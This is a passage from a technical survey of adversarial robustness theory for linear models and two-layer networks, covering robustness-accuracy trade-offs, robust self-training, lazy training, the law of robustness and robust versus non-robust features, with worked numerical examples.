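Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers). The networks needed far more images to reach any given level of robust accuracy than to reach the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. A network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set learned to label every training image correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%.

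### When correctly labelled perturbations mislead the fit

A need for more data does not explain why adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, even though the network labelled all the training images correctly with and without an attack. The network was therefore large enough to fit the perturbed data, but it became less accurate on new images.

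*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reproduced this effect in linear regression without noise. When there are fewer examples than coefficients, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. The paper studies the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. Adding perturbed examples with correct labels can increase the standard test error of this minimum-norm fit.

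Their three-dimensional example, with numbers filled in, has the true function y = x₁ + x₃ and independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero and variances 1, 10 and 1. The adversary may add c(1, 1, −1) to an input for any c between −1 and 1. This never changes y, so the true function has zero standard and robust error. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1, and adversarial training adds the perturbed copy (1, 1, 0), also with y = 1.

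| Fit | Coefficients | Standard squared error | Robust squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| With the perturbed copy | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Fitting the perturbed copy requires the first two coefficients to add up to 1. The shortest vector splits this total equally, which puts a weight of 1/2 on x₂. That coordinate has no effect on y, but its variance is large, so the weight adds a lot of standard error. The fit becomes more robust but less accurate, even though the constraint is correct. With these coefficients, the standard error rises whenever the variance of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁.

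For the general case, let v be the part of the true coefficient vector that the extra examples reveal and w the part that remains unknown. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the extra examples lower the standard error by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The first term is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The second can be negative, because errors that used to offset each other may no longer do so. In the example the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. If all input directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and extra examples never do harm. They are also harmless once the data determine every coefficient, so this trade-off disappears with enough data.

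Raghunathan and colleagues tested that prediction by training networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. The difference in standard test error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They take this as a sign that the difference would vanish with infinite data, but it could also level off above zero.

The third row of the table shows their remedy, robust self-training. It first fits an ordinary model and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains a second model robustly on these inputs and the original labelled data. In the linear case with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this amounts to choosing the fit with predictions closest to the ordinary model's, among all fits that match the labelled data and are unaffected by the permitted perturbations. A weight on x₂ would move the predictions much further from the ordinary model's, so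 the method puts most of the weight on x₁.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting standard error is never higher than the ordinary model's and equals the robust error. The proof assumes noiseless labels and perturbations that never change the label. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a related reason why unlabelled data help. They split the robust error into an accuracy part, which requires labels, and a stability part, which depends only on whether the prediction changes under attack.

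On CIFAR-10 with small perturbation budgets, robust self-training had lower standard error than ordinary training at every sample size. Its absolute gain over plain adversarial training was about three times as large on small training sets as on large ones, as one would expect if adversarial training raises standard error because data are scarce.

### When adversarial training raises the robust error

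In the regression example, the perturbed copy lowered the robust error. But Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that adversarial training can increase the robust error when there are few training examples.

The first coordinate of each input is y·r/2, and the other d − 1 are Gaussian noise, here with variance 1. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so its sign always reveals the label. A classifier that uses this coordinate alone has no errors of either kind. Clarysse and colleagues analyse the linear classifier with the largest margin on the perturbed training data, to which gradient descent on the logistic loss converges. When n is below d − 1, its robust error is

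Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / γ ),

where γ is the largest margin with which the noise coordinates alone can separate the training examples. It is roughly √(d/n). Any increase in the training budget ε_train therefore raises the robust error, whatever the test budget ε_test. Setting ε_test to zero shows that the standard error rises too.

With r = 12, d = 1,000 and n = 50, ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2% at a test budget of 4.5, while adversarial training with the same budget gives about 30%. In adversarial training, the attack shrinks the useful coordinate of each training example from 6 to 1.5 and leaves the noise unchanged. With only 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the noise easily separates the training data, so the classifier comes to rely on it.

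The direction of the attack matters because an ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by ε times the length of w, whichever way w points, so it would leave the largest-margin direction unchanged. Clarysse and colleagues extend their theorem to small ℓ1 attacks, which can concentrate the whole budget on one coordinate, but not to the ℓ∞ attacks common in image benchmarks.

The experiments use visible changes to the object being classified. In one, a network pretrained on ImageNet learned to tell water birds from land birds using the Waterbirds dataset, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The adversary could brighten or darken the bird but not the background. Adversarial training raised the robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. With 20 images, adversarial training made the network slightly less likely to change its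 answer under attack, but this improvement was smaller than the increase in standard error.

Motion blur on the bird gave the same pattern, with harm at 20 images and a benefit at 50. A black square of 2 × 2 pixels also gave this pattern on subsets of CIFAR-10, where searching more thoroughly for the square's worst position during training raised the robust error further. Regularisation such as early stopping did not remove the effect. These results support the explanation, but they concern very small training sets and attacks that hide part of the signal.

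### When more data widens the difference

More training data can at first increase the drop in accuracy from robust training, even though it should reduce a drop caused by scarce data. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. They compare the standard test loss of a robust linear classifier with that of an ordinary one on a Gaussian mixture under ℓ∞ attack. The loss is −y⟨w, x⟩, and every weight must lie between −W and W.

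With this loss, the learner can choose each weight separately. Let m be the average of y times a feature over the training examples. Ordinary training gives the feature a weight of W with the sign of m. Robust training does the same if |m| exceeds ε. Otherwise the best robust weight is 0, because with any other weight the attack would raise the loss by more than the feature lowers it.

Suppose the true mean is 1, σ = 2, W = 1 and ε = 0.9. With one example, both classifiers are so unreliable that their expected losses differ by only 0.03. With 25 examples, the difference is 0.39, because ordinary training almost always gets the sign right, while m still falls below ε about 40% of the time. With 1,600 examples, the difference falls to 0.02. If ε is greater than the true mean, the difference grows with every example.

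Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked whether more data can also raise the standard loss of the robust classifier itself. It can when ε exceeds the mean, because m then settles below ε as the data grows and robust training discards the feature. In the same example with ε = 1.5, the average weight peaks at 0.32 with two examples, then falls to 0.16 with 16 and below 0.01 with 100, so more data first lowers the standard loss and then raises it. The added data reveals a conflict that also exists with infinite data, because an attack of this size reverses the feature.

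Min and colleagues also describe an intermediate regime, with ε just below the mean, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again, but this does not follow from the loss as they define it. The pattern appears if a feature with |m| below ε receives a weight of the opposite sign, but a weight of 0 has lower robust loss. With a weight of 0, the standard loss falls steadily for every ε below the mean. The same error would explain why the limit that Chen and colleagues give for strong attacks is twice as large as it should be, though the rise and fall in their result remains after the correction.

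Neither theorem is about error rates, because both use the linear loss, which also rewards large scores. Min and colleagues prove one result about the error rate, in a deliberately artificial example. Points lie at N separate positions along a horizontal line, at a height of μ above it if their label is positive and μ below it if their label is negative. With no data, a tie-breaking rule chooses the line as the boundary, which classifies every point correctly. A positive training example then pushes the boundary down at its position, far enough that an attack of size ε can't move the example across it. If ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary ends up below the negative point at that position too, so that point is misclassified. Training data that covers more positions therefore produces more errors.

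### Exact errors for linear models

Bounds such as those of Schmidt and colleagues show how the number of examples must grow but do not give the constants. For linear models, exact asymptotics provide them. As the sample size n and the number of coefficients p grow with the ratio n/p fixed, the errors of the trained model converge to values determined by a small system of equations.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) traces the curve of standard against robust squared error for models trained with different attack budgets. It covers noisy labels, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and ℓ2 attacks. As the number of training examples per input dimension (n/p) grows, the curve approaches the best one attainable with infinite data.

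Adversarial training lowers the standard test error when n is smaller than p and raises it when n is much larger than p. Training against an ℓ2 attack shrinks the coefficients, which removes more noise than signal when data are scarce. With plentiful data, the coefficients contain little noise, so shrinking them mostly removes signal.

Raghunathan and colleagues found the reverse, that scarce data caused the harm. The two results are compatible because Javanmard and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a case in which Raghunathan and colleagues prove that correct extra examples are harmless. The harm that remains in Javanmard and colleagues' analysis is the trade-off that regression has even with infinite data. On CIFAR-10, the loss of standard accuracy is greatest with small training sets, which fits Raghunathan and colleagues' account better.

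Since shrinking the weights can help, how a model shrinks them also matters. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) derived exact errors for linear classifiers trained with a penalty on the size of the weights. The standard test error depends only on the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. The boundary error also depends on ε‖w‖\*/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the attack.

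This suggests penalising the dual norm itself, for example the ℓ1 norm when the attack is in ℓ∞. Vilucchio and colleagues found that this can significantly improve both robustness and accuracy compared with other penalties. With scarce data, the choice of norm matters more as the perturbations get larger. Their exact formulas assume Gaussian inputs, so the results are stronger evidence for the principle than for the size of the benefit on images.

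### What training does along the way

These analyses describe the model at the end of training. In July 2026, Sabelli derived the whole learning curve for linear models on Gaussian mixtures in the limit of many dimensions. The training algorithm uses a fresh example at every step, so the curve also gives the error as a function of the number of examples.

For regression on inputs from a single Gaussian, adversarial training behaves like ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the coefficient vector. The strength of the penalty changes during training. Let q be the length of the coefficient vector divided by the root-mean-square prediction error, and let c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.8. The effective penalty is

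λ = (ε² + cε/q) / (1 + cεq),

and the effective step size is 1 + cεq times the nominal one. The penalty is therefore strong while the predictions are poor relative to the size of the coefficients, and it weakens as they improve.

If q converges, the algorithm returns the ridge solution for the final λ. For ε = 0.5 and q = 1, λ is about 0.46. The model then keeps 96% of the true coefficient in a direction where the inputs have variance 10, but only 18% where they have variance 0.1.

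Sabelli also proved that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the most robust coefficients. In ordinary regression without noise, the error is zero at the optimum, so the updates are zero there too. Under attack, some error always remains, so updates from individual examples keep moving the coefficients away from the optimum, and the largest step size that guarantees progress shrinks to zero.

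In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (November 2026), Feng and Paudice study gradient descent on a fixed training set that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. For logistic regression, they prove that any constant step size leads to the direction with the largest margin on the perturbed data. The earlier proof required steps that were exponentially small in √d. The result extends from ℓ∞ to other ℓp attacks, including the ℓ1 attacks covered by Clarysse and colleagues. Training with a larger step would therefore still lead to the harmful solution in their example.

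However, convergence to this direction is slow. After t steps, the distance from it has shrunk in proportion to ln ln t / ln t, which is still 0.19 after a million steps. The training loss also has no convergence rate that holds for all datasets. For every number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size.

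The construction has a single example with one strong coordinate and 16T⁴ weak ones, each smaller than the perturbation budget. The ideal weights on the weak coordinates are zero, but every step overshoots zero, so these weights keep switching sign. Each weight raises the loss only slightly, but together they raise it more than progress on the strong coordinate lowers it. Even after T steps, the loss is not declining steadily.

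In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. Under ordinary training with step size η, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2/η. Under adversarial training, it rises and then drifts well below 2/η. These optimisation findings do not establish whether the resulting networks have lower standard or robust test error.

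### How far extra data has helped on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues measured the effect of extra data in a controlled comparison, training networks of the same architecture with and without 500,000 additional unlabelled images under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used both standard adversarial training and TRADES, a method by Zhang and colleagues that penalises changes in predictions under attack. The last row of the table gives the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, under the same budget.

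| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Most robust model, 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The extra images raised standard and robust accuracy for both adversarial training and TRADES. The gap between the two accuracies narrowed from 41.5 to 33.3 points for adversarial training, but only from 28.6 to 26.6 points for TRADES. The loss of standard accuracy is best measured against an ordinary model trained on the same data, since the extra images help that model too. This loss fell by about two fifths for both methods, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES. Robust self-training therefore reduced the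 loss but did not eliminate it, though elimination would have been possible under the theorem for linear regression.

The 2026 model has a much smaller gap, and the 2020 figures may overstate the older models' robust accuracy, since a 20-step attack gives only a lower bound on robust error. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of extra or synthetic images, because the newer model also differs in size and design. Most of the progress since 2020 has been in robust accuracy. The newer model's standard accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, compared with deficits of 4.6 and 6.7 points in 2020.

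## Width, random features and lazy training in two-layer networks

A linear model has one weight per input coordinate, so the input dimension fixes its size. In a two-layer network, the designer can also change the number of neurons, m, without changing the data. The network's standard and robust test errors depend on m and on how far training moves the neurons' weights from their random initial values.

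### Fixed features and moving weights

In a random-features model, the hidden weights (the weight vectors inside the neurons) are random, independent of the data, and fixed throughout training. Training adjusts only the output weights, which multiply the neurons' outputs. The model is nonlinear in x but linear in the output weights, so fitting it with squared loss is linear regression on m fixed features.

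In lazy training the hidden weights do move, but so little that the network stays close to its first-order expansion around the start:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + the sum over all trained weights of (change in the weight) × (derivative of f₀(x) with respect to it),

where f₀ is the untrained network. These derivatives are fixed features too, and they depend only on the random start.

Wide networks can learn even when each weight vector moves very little, because the effects of these small movements add up. Suppose inputs have length 1 and the output of each of the m neurons is scaled by 1/√m. If every weight vector moves by C₀/√m, the network's output can change by as much as C₀. For example, with 784 input coordinates and initial weights of variance 1, each weight vector starts with a length of about 28. In a network of 100,000 neurons, moving each vector by only 0.03 can change the output by about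 10.

A fully trained network has no such restriction. Its hidden vectors can turn towards the directions that determine the label.

### Accuracy and sensitivity for a quadratic target

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compare these regimes on a regression problem with unlimited data and no label noise. Inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the target is

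f\*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B),

where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The width m and the dimension d grow in proportion.

They measure robustness by the mean squared length of the gradient, E‖∇f(x)‖², which they call sensitivity. A small attack of length ε changes the output by up to about ε‖∇f(x)‖, so low sensitivity means the output is stable on typical inputs. They divide the sensitivity by that of the target, and the squared test error by the target's variance. On this scale, a network that always outputs 0 has test error 1 and sensitivity 0, while an exact copy of the target has test error 0 and sensitivity 1.

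The table applies their formulas to a target that depends equally on all directions (B = I/√d), using quadratic neurons and random weights with no preferred direction.

| Network | m = d/2: test error / sensitivity | m = d: test error / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Random features | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Lazy, trained to the optimum | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 |
| Fully trained | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 |

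In every trained network, the test error and the sensitivity add up to 1. A centred quadratic function with matrix M has variance 2‖M‖² and sensitivity 4‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Training finds the closest function to the target that the network can represent, which splits the target's matrix B into a learned part and a perpendicular remainder. If the learned part holds a share p of ‖B‖², the test error is 1 − p and the sensitivity is p. Learning more of the target therefore lowers the test error and raises the sensitivity by the same amount, because the network's function also gains the slopes of each part it learns.

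Full training learns the m largest eigenvalues of B, so p is their share of the sum of all squared eigenvalues. For random features, p approaches α² as the width grows far beyond d, where

α = tr(BΓ) / (‖B‖‖Γ‖)

and Γ is the covariance matrix of the hidden weights. The number α measures how well the random directions happen to match the target. With neurons that are not quadratic, the sum for random features is certain to reach 1 only in this very wide limit.

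When the target depends on a single direction, a fully trained network learns the target exactly, while a lazy network with m = d/2 has a test error of 0.25. Random features that favour no direction learn almost nothing, even when m is many times d, because α² is 1/d.

Low sensitivity is not the same as low robust error. A network that always outputs 0 is perfectly stable and still wrong. For the target in the table and large d, the robust squared error, again relative to the target's variance, is

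1 − p + (4/√π)·ε·√(p(1 − p)) + 2ε²p.

The middle term arises because the attack pushes the output further in the direction in which it is already wrong. At ε = 0.3, which is about 1% of an input's length when d = 1,000, a fully trained network has these values:

| m/d | Test error | Sensitivity | Robust squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
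| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |

The widest network is the most sensitive but has by far the lowest robust error. When ε is below 1/√2 (about 0.71), learning the whole target gives a lower robust error than learning only part of it. Above that, always outputting 0 gives a lower robust error than matching the target. Dohmatob and Bietti's rule therefore establishes that accuracy conflicts with stability, but standard error conflicts with robust error only for these larger attacks.

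### What lazy training keeps of the initial weights

The untrained network in the table does worse than a constant prediction of 0 on both measures, because its random output is unrelated to the target. Training removes this random part only if it runs long enough.

Dohmatob and Bietti show this for a network that starts from random output weights z⁰ and trains only those weights, with a penalty λ on their squared change. Stopping gradient descent early has roughly the same effect as such a penalty, with λ inversely proportional to the training time. The final output weights are

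(solution of the penalised regression from a zero start) + λ(U + λI)⁻¹z⁰,

where U holds the average product of each pair of neurons' outputs. With λ = 0 the second term vanishes and the start leaves no trace. With a very large λ the network stays untrained.

For quadratic neurons, almost all eigenvalues of U are close to 2, so setting λ = 2 keeps about half of each initial weight. If the initial output weights have variance s²/m and the target has ‖B‖ = 1, this leftover half adds s²/4 to both the test error and the sensitivity without helping to predict the label. Each increase is 0.25 at s = 1 and 4 at s = 4, where the added sensitivity is four times that of the target.

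Dohmatob and Bietti also state a stronger result for lazy training of the hidden layer, that even at the optimum the initial network's sensitivity is added in full while the test error stays the same. This cannot be right, because when m is at least d the test error is zero, so the network equals the target and has the target's gradients. Their proof computes only the sensitivity of the learned change and omits the initial function, which the change cancels. Initial weights do persist when training stops early, uses a penalty, or has a finite training set that leaves some directions undetermined.

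### Attacks on networks near a random start

When the input dimension is high enough, the randomness remaining from the starting weights makes every network in the lazy regime vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) defines a network with m hidden units as lazy if every hidden weight vector lies within C₀/√m of its starting value. The inputs have length 1, the starting weights have variance 1, and the output weights are fixed at random to +1/√m or −1/√m.

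They prove that, with high probability over the random initialization, every network in this regime has a robust error of at least 90% at an ℓ2 budget of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A single gradient step is enough for the attack. The theorem covers any data distribution on the unit sphere and any training algorithm, including adversarial training.

The proof compares the size of the network's output with the size of its gradient. An untrained ReLU network has a typical output of about 0.7, because its neurons' contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. The gradient with respect to the input has a length of about √(d/2), because it is a sum of random vectors with d coordinates. Dividing the output by the length of the gradient gives a distance to the decision boundary of about 1/√d, or 0.036 when d = 784.

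Lazy training changes the output by at most C₀. It switches only about √m of the m neurons on or off at a given input, so the gradient's length stays at least √d/4. The gradient barely changes over a distance of order 1/√d, so the attack can follow it to the boundary.

Suppose the data contain signal but no noise, so every input is +μ or −μ, with ‖μ‖₂ = 1. A classifier that uses the sign of the input's projection onto μ is robust to any perturbation with ℓ₂ norm below 1. A lazy network may label both points correctly but fail under a perturbation with norm of order 1/√d, because most of its input gradient points in a random direction unrelated to μ.

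The theorem applies to widths between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to unspecified constants. If those constants were 1, no width would satisfy both bounds until d reached about 3 million. For values of d typical of image datasets, the evidence therefore comes from experiments.

Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels, and stopped training if any weight vector left the permitted region. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest successful perturbation shrank in proportion to 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. In adversarial training that kept the weights inside the region, robust accuracy dropped to zero once the perturbation budget slightly exceeded 5/√d.

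The problem disappeared when the weights could move further. With 784 pixels and a perturbation budget of 0.2, robust accuracy rose from zero to 100% as the permitted movement passed about 25/√m. These accuracies were measured using projected gradient descent, which may miss some perturbations, and the digits 0 and 1 are unusually easy to separate.

The random initialization matters as much as the small movement of the weights during training. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) subtract two identical copies of the network at initialization, so the initial function and its gradient are both zero. When the input dimension is fixed, very wide networks of this kind reach the best possible rate for robust squared error if training stops early, but not if they fit the label noise completely.

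### When more random features raise the robust error

Random-features models can become less robust with width even under adversarial training. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) study the target y = ⟨β, x⟩ plus noise of variance τ², with standard Gaussian inputs and ‖β‖₂ = 1. The model has N random ReLU features, shifted to have mean zero, and adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of ε fits its output weights to n examples.

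They derive the exact robust squared error in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion. The key step replaces each feature by a simpler one with the same effect on the error,

½⟨w, x⟩ + 0.30u,

where u is independent Gaussian noise. A feature thus carries a linear part, which is useful for this target, and a nonlinear part that acts as pure noise. The attack changes the prediction by nearly the same amount for almost every input, so the problem reduces to a linear one with correlated features. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the formula closely.

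Without an attack, the test error peaks when the width N equals the number of training examples n, and it is lowest at infinite width. With an attack, when n = 3d, there is no label noise and the budget ε is at most 0.5, the robust error is lowest at a finite width above n and then rises. When ε = 0.1 and there are at least 100 examples per dimension, the robust error rises with width over the whole range that Hassani and Javanmard plot.

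For ε ≥ 1 and n = 3d, the trained model's robust error is above 1 + τ² at every width, which is worse than always predicting 0. An attack of this size is strong, since it can change ⟨β, x⟩ by a full standard deviation. But any of these models could predict 0 by setting its output weights to zero, so doing worse than that is a failure of training on a finite sample.

Adding random features to widen a network raises the robust error of the model that adversarial training selects. It never raises the lowest achievable robust error, because the output weights of the extra features can always be set to zero.

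### Why a smooth fit to noisy labels needs many neurons

Narrow networks have a different weakness when they fit noisy labels. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) describes this weakness using the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of the change in output to the distance the input moves. If a network fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly, an attack must move a training input by at least 1/L to change its predicted class.

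They conjectured that for n points spread uniformly over the unit sphere, with random labels, any two-layer network of m neurons that fits the data has

L ≥ c√(n/m),

where c is a constant. Fitting the data at all takes only about n/d neurons, but L is then at least of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about n neurons, one per example. With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, and ignoring constants, this is the difference between 1,000 neurons and a million.

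The case n ≈ d has a short proof. The output of a network with m neurons depends only on the projection of the input onto m directions. Two random points with opposite labels lie about √2 apart, but their projections are typically only about √(2m/d) apart. The output has to change by 2 over that shorter distance, so its slope must be of order √(d/m).

One neuron per example is also enough for a smooth fit. The network

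f(x) = 10y₁·ReLU(⟨x₁, x⟩ − 0.9) + … + 10y_n·ReLU(⟨x_n, x⟩ − 0.9)

assigns each example a neuron that is active only near that example. In high dimensions these active regions do not overlap, so the fit is exact and L is 10. But the network outputs 0 everywhere else, which makes it useless on most fresh inputs. A smooth fit protects the training examples and guarantees nothing about robust test error.

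Bubeck and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 random examples and measured their largest gradient across 1,000 random points. This maximum stayed roughly constant as d grew when m = n, but grew in proportion to √d when m = 10n/d.

Bubeck and Sellke later proved a general law for models with p parameters of bounded size. If the average squared training error is below the variance of the label noise by a margin κ, then L is at least of order κ√(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about md parameters, so the bound again scales as √(n/m). *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends this law to mixtures of input distributions and to dependent samples, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers.

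*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved the original conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU networks with weights of any size. Each ReLU neuron creases the function along a hyperplane, and creases along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't have a crease that changes its slope by more than 2L, so a network with a small Lipschitz constant is equivalent to one with bounded weights. This argument fails for three-layer networks, which can violate the law if their weights are very large.

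### Existence and training

The results concern different sets of networks and different data.

| Result | Data | Width | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob and Bietti | Unlimited, noiseless, quadratic target | Proportional to d | The one that each training regime produces |
| Wang and colleagues | Any distribution on the unit sphere | Between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24) | All those close to a random start |
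| Hassani and Javanmard | Finite sample, noisy linear target | Proportional to n and d | The one that adversarial training selects |
| Shmalo | Finite sample, noisy labels | Any; the bound is informative when m is well below n | All those that fit part of the noise |

The law of robustness shows that narrow networks cannot fit noisy labels smoothly, but it does not guarantee that training a wide network will produce a smooth one. The construction with one neuron per example proves that a smooth fit exists at width n, but its hidden vectors point at the training examples. A lazy network of the same width keeps its hidden vectors close to their random starting directions, where Wang and colleagues' theorem applies.

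The law does not apply to Hassani and Javanmard's narrow models because they don't fit the noise. A model with few features can have large training errors, a small Lipschitz constant and a lower robust error than a wide one. The law also does not apply to Dohmatob and Bietti's networks, because their training labels contain no noise and a network can fit them exactly without being steeper than the target.

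## Robust and non-robust features in a patch model

When several directions in the data predict the label, a network trained outside the lazy regime may learn one that a small perturbation can reverse. Li and Li (2025) analyse such a case in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, which is separate from their paper on robust overfitting. Each input has a few patches with a strong feature and many with a weak one. With ordinary training, the network learns the weak feature, while adversarial training halts that learning and causes the network to learn the strong feature.

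### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between robust and non-robust features. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive when an adversary applies the worst permitted perturbation to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, like the weak features in the linear example by Tsipras and colleagues.

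To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

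With random target classes, the new network labelled 63.3% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so the visible content of the training images consistently predicted the wrong class. The network still labelled 43.7% of test images correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the next class, which a network relying on visible content would have chosen. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network labelled only 5.8% correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. The perturbations that fool an ordinary network therefore contain patterns that predict the label on new images.

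In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the training image. The adjusted image was given the training image's label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, with attack budgets measured in ℓ2 norm.

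| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when the images were rebuilt to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. The vulnerability of ordinary networks thus depends on the data as well as the training method. But the new network was less robust than the original robust network, partly because the rebuilt images differed from normal ones.

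These experiments do not show that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and treats them separately.

### A strong feature in few patches, a weak one in many

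In Li and Li's data, each class j has a robust feature u_j and a non-robust feature v_j. All of these vectors have length 1 and lie along different coordinate axes, so they are perpendicular to each other. An input of class y consists of patches of two types,

strong patch = αu_y + ξ

weak patch = βv_y + ξ,

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The strengths satisfy α > ε > β, with α well above the other two. There are also enough weak patches that the sum of β³ over them is much larger than the sum of α³ over the strong patches.

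Li and Li compare the strong patches to a cat's ears, which a person notices at once but which fill little of the image. They compare the weak patches to the texture of its fur, which covers much more of the image and looks like noise.

The simulation has two classes and 16 patches of 100 numbers each. One patch has a strong feature with α = 2, and the other 15 have a weak feature with β = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, so its length is about 1, the same as the weak feature's. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 1.2.

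Because the features lie along coordinate axes, the adversary can change the strength of every feature in every patch by up to 1.2. It can erase a weak feature and replace it with the other class's weak feature, but it can reduce the strong feature from 2 to no lower than 0.8.

The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network with a separate set of weight vectors, or filters, for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Its activation function φ is a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative inputs z, equals z³/(3ϱ²) for z between 0 and a threshold ϱ, and rises with slope 1 above ϱ.

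### Two networks that fit the same data

Li and Li first compare two networks with a single filter per class. One uses γv_i for class i and the other uses γu_i, where γ is large. Both fit the training data perfectly, so training loss is no basis for preferring either.

If we ignore the noise and the small constant in φ, the weak-feature network in the simulation gives the correct class a score of 15γ and the other class 0. An adversary can remove v_y from each weak patch and add 1.2 times the other class's weak feature. The scores then become 0 and 18γ, so the prediction changes.

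The strong-feature network gives the correct class a score of 2γ, which an attack on the strong patch can lower only to 0.8γ. The other class still has a score of 0, and Li and Li conclude that this network is robust. But the adversary can also add 1.2 of the other class's strong feature to all 16 patches. The network sums over patches, so the other class's score rises to 19.2γ and this network's prediction changes too.

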